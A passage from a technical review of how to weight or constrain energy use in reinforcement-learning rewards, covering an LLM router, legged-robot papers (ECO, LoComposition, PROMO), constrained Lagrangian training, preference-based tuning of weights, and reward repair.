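Ranking keeps the penalty within fixed limits but discards the size of the differences in energy use. In the paper's example, four models use 85, 95, 280 and 3,800 J, and their ranks are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Moving from the first model to the second raises the router's penalty as much as moving from the third to the fourth, though the first move adds 10 J and the other adds 3,520 J. For the same question, the penalty per added joule is therefore 352 times as large in the first move as in the other.

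The router also has to choose a model before it knows which answers are correct. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is 3p − 1 − λpz. At λ = 0.4, if the model that uses the least energy is right half the time, the one that uses the most is worth choosing if it is right at least 58% of the time, whether it uses twice as much energy or forty times as much. This matters because energy use was very uneven across questions. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, made up 13% of the test questions but more than half of the energy use under some of the learned routers. A penalty in joules would have fallen most heavily on those questions.

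The same formula multiplies the energy penalty by p, so it barely penalizes energy use on questions the models are unlikely to answer correctly. If all nine models would fail, the formula does not favor the one that uses the least energy, although the operator still pays for the electricity.

The main version of the router reached 60.9% accuracy at 1,692 J per question. UniRoute, an earlier router, reached 61.8% at 2,192 J. But sending every question to one fixed model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave 64.0% at 282 J, a higher accuracy for a sixth of the main router's energy. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that this model scored only 26% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, where the router scored 52%. That matters to a user who mostly asks hard reasoning questions, but the fixed model was clearly the better choice on this mix. The router's energy figure also leaves out the energy used by the router itself.

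The router used 297 J in the run with λ at 0.3, compared with 812 J in the most similar run at 0.4, even though a lower λ penalizes energy use less. In the 0.3 run, it sent every question to Llama 3.1 8B and its accuracy was 57.3%. As with the walking robots, training can settle on a simple policy that would be hard to predict from the weight alone.

That run allows a rough comparison with GreenServ, another router in the study, which subtracts energy whether or not the answer is correct. GreenServ reached 56.7% at 277 J, which is nearly the same result. But the routers also learn in different ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about which kind of penalty is better.

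### Answers that nobody can check

All of these language-model experiments used questions with checkable answers, and none of the rewards came from people's preferences. Peng and colleagues say it remains to be explored whether their method works for open-ended text. The main obstacle is that applying the penalty only to correct answers has no obvious meaning there.

A designer could apply the length penalty only to answers whose learned reward R exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the penalty is 1. An answer that scores 5.1 ends up with 4.1, while a slightly worse one that scores 4.9 keeps its 4.9, so the model learns to stay just below the threshold. The router avoids this because a correct answer scores 3 points more than a wrong one before the energy penalty, and that gap is far larger than the penalty. Learned scores have no such gap, and R's zero point is arbitrary,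 so it doesn't help in placing the threshold.

Unlike a motor's current, an answer's length is also visible to raters. If raters prefer longer answers because they contain more useful detail, a length penalty works against what they want. If they prefer them only because longer answers look more thorough, the penalty corrects an error in R. The comparisons look the same in both cases. If raters already mark down rambling answers, the penalty may also count the same fault twice.

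The delivery robot falls between the two kinds of task. Its maker can check whether the parcel arrived, so it could penalize energy use only on successful deliveries and use R to score how the robot walks. The robot would then gain nothing by standing still to save energy. But it would also receive no energy penalty for failed attempts, and a robot that thrashes against a step it can't climb drains its battery and heats its motors, whereas a language model that gives a long wrong answer only wastes electricity and the user's time.

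## Limiting energy by a constraint instead of a weight

The delivery robot's maker may not know how many units of R a joule is worth, but probably knows how long the battery has to last. A 400 Wh battery and a four-hour round allow an average of 100 W. If the computer and electronics draw 40 W, that leaves 60 W for the motors. Constrained reinforcement learning can use such a limit directly. It maximises the reward subject to average power staying at or below a budget b, adjusting λ during training until the robot meets the budget.

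All the robot experiments in this section used hand-written rewards. Language model developers have trained on learned rewards under constraints, but those constraints limited harmful content, not energy.

### Three gaits under a 40 W limit

Suppose the robot can stand, walk or run. The last three columns give the combined reward per second at three energy weights.

| | Power (W) | R per second | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
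|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking | 35 | 5 | 3.25 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Running | 90 | 8 | 3.5 | −1 | −10 |

The three weights select running, walking and standing. If the customers answered less consistently, so that the fitted R came out half as large, walking would be worth 2.5. Its combined reward at λ = 0.1 would be −1, so the robot would stand still. A limit of 40 W on each policy would still select walking, because it rules out running and walking scores higher than standing at any scale of R.

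If the limit applies to average power, the robot can do slightly better by walking ten elevenths of the time and running the rest. This mixture uses exactly 40 W and earns 5.27. No fixed λ reliably produces it. Running is best when λ is below 3/55 (about 0.055), and walking is best between 3/55 and 0.143. At 3/55, walking, running and every mixture of the two tie.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example that doesn't involve energy. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. With fixed weights on the three regions, the agent spends too long in one of them, except at one exact combination of weights that gives all policies the same score.

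### How the multiplier changes during training

Write R(π) and P(π) for the average reward and average power of a policy π. The standard method combines them in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(P(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

Training searches for the policy with the highest L when λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is set to make L as low as possible. If a policy exceeds the budget, increasing λ lowers its L without limit. If it stays within the budget, its lowest L is R(π), at λ = 0. The best policy is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

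Each round of training has three steps:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the software records the rewards and the average power P.
2. The learning algorithm improves the policy on R − λE, treating λ as fixed. (The term λb is the same for every policy, so it drops out.)
3. The software replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(P − b)), where η is a step size. So λ rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under.

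Take b = 40 W and η = 0.001, and assume the algorithm finds the best gait for the current λ in every round. At λ = 0 the robot runs, which is 50 W over budget, so λ rises to 0.05. Running is still best, so λ rises to 0.10. At that value the robot walks, which is 5 W under budget, and λ falls by 0.005 a round. After ten rounds of walking, λ is back at 0.05, the robot runs for one round, and the cycle repeats. Average power over each cycle is exactly 40 W.

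If the maker stops training at a random moment, though, the finished robot will probably walk at 35 W but could run at 90 W. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this problem is general: the sequence of policies satisfies the limit on average, but the last one may not. They instead train a policy that takes λ as an input and behaves well for any value of it, and they keep updating λ after training. λ then tracks how far the robot has exceeded the limit, so the robot would run for a while and then walk until its average power was back within the limit.

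Real training also tends to oscillate, because a policy takes many rounds to respond to a new λ. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw overshoot or oscillation in most of their simulated tasks, where robots had to reach goals while limiting contact with hazards. A larger η damped the oscillations but eventually lowered the reward, because λ swung between extremes. They got better results by making λ depend on the current excess and how fast the cost was rising, as well as on the accumulated excess.

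The scale of R still affects training, even though it doesn't change which policy is best under the budget. If R is halved and η stays at 0.001, λ eventually jumps from 0.025 to 0.075, where standing scores highest. The robot then cycles through one round of standing, two of walking and one of running. Average power is still 40 W, but average R is about 15% lower than it could be. Halving η as well restores the original cycle. Stooke and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they multiplied rewards by 10 or by 0.1. They nearly removed it by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. A designer who keeps refitting R during training would need a similar correction.

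### Constraints with learned rewards

The closest existing case is Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF), a method for language models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as fitting a reward to people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost to their judgements of harmfulness, then maximising the reward while limiting the average cost. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), standard methods of this kind also alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

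A cost learned from comparisons has no natural units, so a limit on it can be as hard to interpret as a weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes one solution, in which people compare pairs of recordings and also label each recording as safe or unsafe. The labels show where the limit lies. A limit on energy use doesn't need this step because it can be set in physical units such as watts.

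*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the multiplier method guarantees the limit only on average, and that developers can't average the parameters of a large model to get a single policy that meets it. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only to cost above the limit. In the three-gait example, the score becomes

R − w × max(0, P − 40)

Any w above 0.06 selects walking. Even a very large w doesn't select standing, because walking has no excess energy use to penalise. The smallest workable w still depends on the scale of R, but the designer only has to choose a w above that minimum.

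### ECO: energy in the constraint

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the energy of BRUCE, a humanoid robot that is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. Their reward has a dozen hand-written terms, including scores for following the commanded speed and for lifting the feet. Training also had to respect two limits, one on the motors' mechanical energy and one on asymmetry between the left and right legs. At 0.1 m/s the energy budget was 60 J per 24-second episode, or 2.5 W. (The paper prints a minus sign in the update for λ where the Lagrangian requires a plus, but it describes λ rising when the robot is over budget.)

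Over ten training runs in simulation, energy use settled near 60 J and the robot stayed upright for almost the whole episode. The baseline was PPO, the standard learning algorithm for walking robots, with an ordinary energy penalty. None of the nine energy weights tested, between 0.001 and 0.1, worked well, because low weights hardly reduced energy use and high ones made the robot fall often.

They also tried three other constrained methods:

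- P3O, which uses a fixed penalty above the limit, met both limits but took longer.
- IPO, which uses a penalty that steepens near the limit, missed the energy limit at one setting. At ten times that setting it met the limit, but the robot fell sooner.
- CRPO, which switches between raising the reward and lowering whichever cost is too high, met both limits but trained unstably.

It is a little surprising that no fixed weight worked, because the best policy under a budget also maximises R − λE for some λ, leaving aside mixtures. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues started λ at zero, so the robot could learn to walk before energy mattered much, while the fixed penalties seem to have applied in full from the start. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a budget from the benefit of raising the energy weight gradually. A fairer test would slowly raise the fixed weight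 to the value λ reached.

On the real robot at about 0.12 m/s, the motors used 1.7 W with ECO, 3.9 W with PPO and 9.1 W with a controller that plans with a physical model. Huang and colleagues report that ECO used about 2.3 times less energy than PPO on the robot, compared with only about 1.4 times less in simulation. The hardware figures are averages over ten 10-second runs, power varied a lot, and the researchers selected recordings with similar speeds. They don't report which energy weight they used for PPO on the robot. The factor of 2.3 is therefore good evidence that ECO's gait is energy-efficient on this robot, but weak evidence of how much energy a constraint saves in general.

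The budget also needed tuning. PPO used about 100 J per episode, so the researchers tried budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J and looked for the lowest at which the robot still learned to stay upright. This took five training runs instead of nine, and each budget had a physical meaning, which is an advantage. But the researchers judged the budgets by stability and didn't ask whether people liked the resulting walk. A finer search suggested that 50 J would also have worked.

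Adding more constraints made training worse. With five constraints, including limits on foot clearance and self-collision, the robot fell much sooner, and no method met the self-collision limit. But with energy as the only constraint, the robot walked unnaturally.

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026) compared the same three options (no energy term, a fixed weight and a budget) on three simulated underwater vehicles and four tasks. The budget gave the lowest power in all twelve cases, 14% to 65% below training with no energy term. The fixed weight increased power in six of the twelve. But the fixed-weight term rewarded small motor commands, while the budget limited electrical power, so much of the difference could come from how energy was measured rather than from the use of a budget.

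### Constraints as terminations

A Lagrange multiplier suits a limit on an average. For a limit that applies at every moment, such as the torque a motor can safely produce, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced "constraints as terminations." When the robot breaks a limit, the software computes

δ = p × (size of the violation) / (largest recent violation)

and caps it at p. It then multiplies the reward for that step, and all later rewards, by 1 − δ. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies. Suppose the torque limit is 20 newton-metres, p is 0.25 and the largest recent excess is 8. A torque of 24 then costs the robot 12.5% of its future reward. The simulation carries on as normal, so the robot can learn to recover.

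In simulation on the Solo12 robot, torque exceeded its limit 0.5% of the time with this method, compared with 8% for a version of P3O. Chane-Sane and colleagues raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most limits and set it to 1 only for collisions and hard footfalls. When they set p to 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing, probably because almost everything it did at first broke some limit and ended its reward.

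The method assumes rewards are never negative, because shrinking a negative reward would favour breaking the limit. A designer who normalises R to an average of zero would therefore have to add a constant to it before using the method.

### LoComposition: energy in the penalty

*LoComposition* uses this method to limit a Unitree Go2's joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, body tilt and changes in motor commands. Energy stays in the reward as a penalty on mechanical power, with a weight that rises from zero to 0.008 per watt during training. The robot also receives a map of the height of the ground around it. The researchers removed or replaced these parts one at a time:

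| Version | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Time over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| No energy term | 3.7 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| No terrain map | 1.4 | – | 1.4% |
| No limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| Penalties instead of constraints | 3.0 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Conventional reward | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |

Without hardware limits, the robot had the highest cost of transport in the table, even though its reward penalised power. It made progress by exploiting simulator errors, using motions that would be unsafe on a real Go2. An energy penalty therefore doesn't keep a robot within its hardware limits.

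Replacing the constraints with penalties did much less harm. The robot still learned an efficient trot, but it exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often and, at worst, by about 14 times as much. This comparison is less thorough than the others because the researchers tried only three penalty weights (0.1, 10 and 50) and trained three runs at each weight instead of twelve. Only the weight of 10 produced a stable trot, and a weight between 10 and 50 might have done better.

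Without the terrain map, the robot held one front leg out ahead and felt for obstacles. The paper argues that the map is what lets the robot save energy and still cross rough ground, since it can step low on flat ground and lift its feet only where it needs to. With the full design, the robot raised its feet 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground. But in an appendix test, a robot with neither the map nor the energy term also reached a terrain level of only 1.4. The missing map is enough to explain the failure, so this ablation provides little evidence about the energy term.

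The hardware trials compared only the full design and the version without an energy term. Each robot made five attempts at each course.

| Course | No energy term | Full design |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Steps of 10 and 20 cm, then a ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Ramp up to a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

On flat ground, the energy term cut the cost of transport from 1.49 to 0.73. On the two obstacle courses, it also cut the share of time the robot spent over a limit from about 15% to about 1%. The robot without the energy term had climbed harder terrain in simulation, but it bounded, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time. Adding a 20-millisecond delay to the simulated controls nearly tripled that robot's speed error and raised the full design's by about a third. Here, saving energy made the robot more reliable. Both robots trained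 with constraints, so the trials don't show whether constraints work better than penalties on hardware.

### Why the two designs make opposite choices

Huang and colleagues trained BRUCE for one walking speed at a time, with a separate energy budget for each: 60 J at 0.1 m/s, 70 J at 0.15 m/s and 80 J at 0.2 m/s. A single number can describe economical walking under such steady conditions. The Go2 in *LoComposition*, however, had to follow commands of up to 1.6 m/s over stairs, slopes and rough ground. A fixed budget large enough for stairs would let the robot waste energy on flat ground. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest relaxing the budget when the robot detects stairs.

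Limiting average energy use over all terrain would avoid the problem, because the robot could use less energy on flat ground and more on stairs. But the multiplier would then settle on a value that applies the same penalty per joule on all terrain, which a fixed weight already does. That value would also depend on how many stairs the training terrain included.

The two papers also treat different quantities as negotiable. *LoComposition* limits torque because a motor has a torque it shouldn't exceed, but no particular number of joules makes a stair climb unacceptable. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties, except for soft preferences and proxies with no clear threshold. BRUCE's 60 J budget wasn't a real threshold either. The researchers searched for a low budget because they wanted to minimise energy and had found no penalty weight that did so.

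*LoComposition* could use a fixed weight partly because its task reward has a fixed scale. The score for following commands is at most 1.5, so a penalty of 0.008 per watt cancels the maximum score at about 188 W. For two larger robots, the researchers scaled the weight in proportion to body mass, and both robots learned an efficient trot. A learned reward has no fixed scale, so ECO's constraint suits the delivery robot better if the maker can name a sensible energy budget. Limits on torque and motor temperature should be constraints whether or not the energy limit is one.

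### Problems that a budget doesn't solve

Battery life sets the highest acceptable budget, but a lower one may be better. With a budget of 60 W, training doesn't push the robot to use less than 60 W, even if it could do nearly as well on 45 W. The final λ gives the maker some guidance, since it shows how much R the robot gives up for the last joule it saves. If λ is close to zero, the maker can lower the budget with little loss of R. If λ is high, a slightly larger battery might be worth the money. However, using λ this way requires interpreting the scale of R again.

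A budget can also be too tight. In the underwater experiments, one vehicle successfully held its position 71% of the time with no energy term but only 56% of the time under its budget, which prevented the strong corrections it needed. A legged robot can nearly always meet a tight average budget by doing less. With a limit of 20 W in the three-gait example, the best policy walks 57% of the time and stands for the rest, so the inactivity solution partly returns. A fallen robot may also use little power, so falls in some training episodes would let the robot use more energy in others. The maker therefore has to check the delivery rate as well as the average power.

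If the budget is below what even a motionless robot uses, no policy can meet it. For example, the maker might count the 40 W for electronics but set the total at 30 W. λ then rises to whatever cap the software has, R stops mattering, and the robot stands still while remaining over budget. The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Even when an economical gait exists, a budget doesn't help the robot discover it. Choi and colleagues criticize both penalties and constraints for this, since both act on total energy and not on how the legs share the work.

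The budget limits only the quantity that the formula measures, and only under training conditions. ECO's formula, for example, counts mechanical work but not the heat from holding a crouch. BRUCE met its 3.3 W budget in the simulator used for training, but used 3.5 W at 0.2 m/s in a second simulator.

Finally, a budget doesn't correct errors in R, such as the overrated answers that *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes in language models. In the earlier example, R overrates dragging the hind legs but still scores it below ordinary walking, and dragging uses 60 J instead of 200 J. If the limit per trip is 200 J or more, the robot walks, because energy use within the limit doesn't affect its reward. A limit of 100 J rules out walking, so the robot drags its legs, as it did under a fixed λ of 0.02.

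Designers can also constrain the learned reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that trains a language model to reach a chosen level of learned reward and no higher. The developers first find the level beyond which higher scores no longer mean better answers. For this they need a more trustworthy judge than R. In the delivery robot's case, they would ask customers to compare new clips.

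## Letting people set and correct the trade-off

A maker who can't name a sensible energy budget still has to decide how much of the robot's service quality to give up for longer battery life. People can help by comparing behaviours that differ in both quality and energy use.

Learning part of a reward from people doesn't determine how to weight it against the rest. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) used approvals, corrections and gaze to learn a penalty for side effects such as broken vases. They then added this penalty to the task reward, using two weights that a designer sets by hand.

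### From objectives to a range of weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a process for choosing the terms of a reward and their weights. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment or user study.

The designer first lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until the answer is something fundamental. For a self-driving car, avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes are both ways to make the trip cheaper, which the designer can measure in dollars. The delivery robot's maker might want to save energy so that the robot finishes its round on one charge, or so that its motors don't overheat, and each reason requires a different measurement.

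The second step selects which measurements go into the reward. The designer draws a graph of what causes what. A measurement is covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers everything important. If energy per delivery alone determines how many deliveries the robot makes on a charge, the reward needs only one of the two, and including both would count the same thing twice. Motor temperature depends on torque and on the weather, so the designer has to include either temperature itself or both causes. But a weighted sum of the causes could miss a sharp limit, such as a motor's shutdown temperature.

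Leaving out an important term can greatly reduce performance. Chen and colleagues also trained on subsets of their three learned scores. Training on the speed score alone produced no useful walking, and training on all three achieved nearly twice the return of the best pair.

In the third step, people's answers narrow down the weights. Take a reward with two features, w₁R − w₂E. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no ranking, so only the ratio λ = w₂/w₁ matters. Suppose the maker has frozen R and shows a customer pairs of clips labelled with their energy use:

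- The robot climbs a step with a high, sure motion or a low shuffle. The high step scores 1.5 units more and uses 50 J more. The customer picks the high step, so 1.5 is more than 50λ, and λ is below 0.03 per joule.
- The robot lowers the parcel slowly or quickly. The slow version scores 0.5 units more and also uses 50 J more. The customer picks the quick version, so 0.5 is less than 50λ, and λ is above 0.01.

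A third question could offer 1 unit for 50 J, and the answer would halve the remaining range at 0.02. Five answers after the first two would narrow the range to less than 0.001. With more features, each answer removes all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The software picks a question whose boundary passes near the centre of the remaining region. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

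Finding real clips with exactly the right differences would be hard, so Shi and Knox invent the pairs, like "would you rather" questions, and round the numbers for readability. They also note that the answers can never contradict each other, because each question is about weights that earlier answers have not ruled out.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. Suppose the right λ is 0.02 and customers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The high step in the first pair is then better by only 0.5 units overall, so a customer picks it 62% of the time. The other 38% of the time, the software permanently rules out the right λ. The maker could ask 100 customers each question and use the majority's answer, which would be right about 99% of the time for the first pair. But as the questions close in on the right λ, even a large group's majority answer gets closer to chance.

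A probabilistic fit avoids ruling out weights because of a single answer. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes a method that recovers weights on energy and comfort from noisy comparisons. Its estimates became less certain at energy weights above about 0.6, which the paper attributes to less consistent answers. Having fewer data points in that range could have the same effect.

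### Checking hand-set weights against comparisons

A designer who prefers to set λ by hand can measure how well the resulting reward matches people's choices. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs of trajectories that the reward ranks as the person did, minus the share that it ranks the other way. A reward that agrees with a person on 80 of 100 pairs gets 0.6. The calculation needs no training, so the designer can try hundreds of values of λ in seconds.

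Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on these six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Tuning was still laborious with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it.

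The useful pairs for λ are those in which people prefer the motion that uses more energy. Pairs that include rapid foot-tapping raise the coefficient whether the value of λ is good or bad.

### Choosing the trade-off after training

*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator change the trade-off on a finished robot without retraining it. Its policy for the Unitree Go2 takes as input three priorities, for following commands, stability and efficiency, which add up to 100%. During training, the software drew these priorities at random for each run. Terms for posture and foot contact keep fixed weights, so the operator can't trade them away. With this design, the robot fell in 6% of difficult simulated tests, compared with up to 21.8% for alternative designs.

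On the real robot, giving efficiency 80% of the priority cut energy use per metre by 11% to 30% compared with equal priorities, depending on the type of command. Giving 80% to following commands cut the position error by 24% to 39%. Each figure comes from five trials per setting. The experiment shows that the control works but not where to set it, because the rewards were hand-written and nobody asked bystanders which setting they liked.

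With such a policy, the delivery robot's maker could easily film the robot at the same doorstep at ten priority settings and let customers choose between the clips. That is probably easier for customers than the task in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where each comparison comes with a stated set of weights and the answer may depend on them. Few customers could say which clip is better if energy counts for 30%.

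### Repairing a reward that overrates something

Getting λ right doesn't help if R scores some motion wrongly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair, which adds a learned correction g to a flawed hand-written reward. The sum has the same form as a residual reward, but the method differs in which behaviours people compare and where the correction may apply.

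Each round has three steps:

1. The software trains a policy on the current reward. If the reward overrates some behaviour, the policy will tend to show it.
2. People compare episodes from this policy with episodes from a reference policy, such as an older controller.
3. The software refits g to all the comparisons so far, and the next round begins.

Besides fitting people's choices, the third step applies two penalties. If the original reward already ranked a pair as people did, the first penalty keeps the correction g near zero on both episodes. If the original reward got the pair wrong, the second penalty keeps g near zero only on the episode people preferred, so the correction has to come mostly from lowering the score of the episode they rejected. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, which lets g raise scores if the original reward was too low somewhere.

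In the dragging robot example, suppose R − 0.02E is the flawed reward. It gives dragging the hind legs 2.8 and last year's walk 1.0, although customers prefer last year's walk. Suppose it also gives an accurate score of 1.6 to a brisker walk, which nobody has compared with the others. If the correction lowers dragging to 0.9, the brisker walk has the highest score, and the robot learns it in the next round. An ordinary fit might instead raise last year's walk to 2.9, and the robot would go back to that.

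The researchers tested the method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The insulin task is the most similar to adding an energy term, because its flawed reward weights the cost of treatment so heavily that the policy sacrifices the patient's health. In all four tasks, the repaired reward led to a better policy than the reference policy. Over nine runs per task, the method significantly outperformed every alternative at some stage in three of the tasks, and no alternative ever significantly outperformed it. In the tomato world, even after 1,800 comparisons, a reward learned from scratch still made the robot stay at a single tomato.

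Although the method needs fewer comparisons, each round still used 361 for the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. A program made all of them using the true reward. In the tomato task, doubling the noise in its answers made the results worse. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually harmed the patient again. The method also failed when the starting reward was random, so it needs a reward that is at least partly right.

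Repair can also stop too early. Once the new policy beats the reference and the original reward also ranks it higher, the comparisons prompt no further changes, even if a better policy exists.

Repair can also cancel an energy penalty, as a residual reward can, if the people comparing episodes don't know how much energy each one used. The maker can avoid this by repairing R alone and subtracting λE afterwards.

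### Treating the written reward as evidence

The idea that a written reward is only incomplete evidence of what its designer wants goes back to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In its example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so the reward gives no useful guidance about it, and a robot that follows the reward as written may drive straight through lava.

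Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the test settings)

Here β measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Alice's tests contained no lava, so rewards that penalize lava heavily are as likely as rewards that ignore it. The robot samples likely rewards and plans for the worst case among them. In small grid worlds, robots that did this entered lava much less often than robots that took the designer's reward literally.

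The same reasoning applies to a hand-tuned λ. Suppose the maker chose 0.02 after tests on flat ground, where every value from 0.01 to 0.05 produces the same trot. Those tests give no reason to prefer 0.02 to any other value in that range. But in the doorstep example, values below 0.03 favour the high step and the rest favour the shuffle, so the maker's choice isn't evidence that customers should get the high step.

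In this example, the result of planning for the worst case depends on which option counts as zero. If the shuffle counts as zero, the high step is worth between −1 and +1 depending on λ, so its worst case is −1 and the robot shuffles. If the high step counts as zero, the robot takes the high step by the same calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this dependence on the reference point in their appendix. Using the robot's starting position as the reference makes it tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. For a delivery robot, that is the inactivity solution again. They also note that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things along with bad ones, and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

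Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same inference to make reward design easier. People wrote a separate reward for each environment, and software inferred one common reward from all of them. In two user studies, this took 51% less time than writing a single reward for every environment, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments was 70% smaller. But participants were trying to reproduce a path they had been shown, so the studies measured how well they could turn a known goal into numbers, not whether they knew what they wanted.

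The maker could use this method to tune λ separately for pavements, stairs and doorsteps. But it assumes that all the answers reflect one true reward. If energy use should be penalized less on a customer's doorstep than on an empty pavement, the reward needs a term for location. Otherwise, the inferred λ will be a compromise that suits neither.

### Checks before deployment

Whatever method produced λ, the maker should log energy use and ratings separately, because the total can rise while ratings fall. The ratings should come from people, since R may be inaccurate for the new behaviour. Mousa and colleagues' results are easy to interpret partly because they report energy per metre and position error separately.

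The maker should also translate λ into plain units, so that a manager who has never heard of reward functions can judge whether the trade-off sounds right. At λ = 0.02, one unit of R offsets 50 J, and 73% of customers prefer a motion that scores one unit higher than another. If the robot climbs 1,000 steps on a round, 50 J per step adds up to 50 kJ, or about eight minutes of operation at 100 W. At this setting, the robot therefore gives up at most about eight minutes of a four-hour round to climb in a way that about three in four customers prefer.

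Another check is to score a policy that does nothing. In an example from the 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving that ends in a crash one time in ten earns 4 on average, more than staying parked, although most people would surely rather leave the car at home. An energy penalty of 5 per trip happens to correct this ranking, but a penalty above 10 would make even the safe drive score lower than staying parked. The delivery robot's maker can run the same test by calculating the combined reward of a motionless robot over a full episode and including clips of it among the comparisons.

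Finally, customers should compare the policy trained with the energy term against one trained without it. These comparisons also test R, because R predicts their results. In the dragging example, R scores walking 1 unit above dragging, which predicts that 73% of customers will prefer walking. The correct gap is 4 units, so about 98% will. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, which is easily small enough to expose the mistake.

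### Who should answer, and what they need to know

People can't see energy use in a video, and a label in joules would mean little to most of them. Labels such as "delivers 38 parcels per charge" and "delivers 40 parcels per charge" are easier to compare. But people might give too much weight to a prominent number, so the maker could show the labels to only half of the customers. It can then fit R to the unlabelled comparisons and use the labelled ones to find λ.

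A more serious objection is that customers don't pay for the electricity, although its price hardly matters here. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a full 400 Wh battery holds 8 cents' worth. The larger loss from wasted energy is the deliveries the robot can't make before its battery runs out, or the money the maker has to spend on a larger battery. If customers bear this loss through higher fees or later parcels, the maker can say so in the question, although people may promise to pay more than they would. The auctions that Medrano and colleagues ran with exoskeleton wearers avoided this problem by using real money. If customers bear none of the loss, the maker should work out the price of a joule from its own costs and ask customers only about the service.

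Users and operators may also want different trade-offs. Suppose the customers' answers put λ below 0.03 and the operations manager's answers put it above 0.04. No value satisfies both, and the process that Shi and Knox describe would hide the conflict if both sides' answers were pooled. After the customers' answers, the software would ask only about values below 0.03, so the manager could never choose a value above 0.04. The maker should find a range for each group separately and compare the two. If the ranges don't overlap, more comparisons won't help, and someone with the authority has to choose between them.

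Customers also differ from one another. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) suggests that a young child may want a slower, calmer gait than an adult does. In its method, a language model proposes a few gaits to match a description, the user ranks them, and software fits the settings of an already trained policy to the ranking. As few as four queries were enough, and users preferred the results to those of competing methods 76% of the time. The settings covered speed, body pitch and type of gait, but not energy. A maker who let each household tune its robot this way would still have to set λ and decide whether to exempt a household's preferred gait from the energy penalty if it uses a lot of energy.
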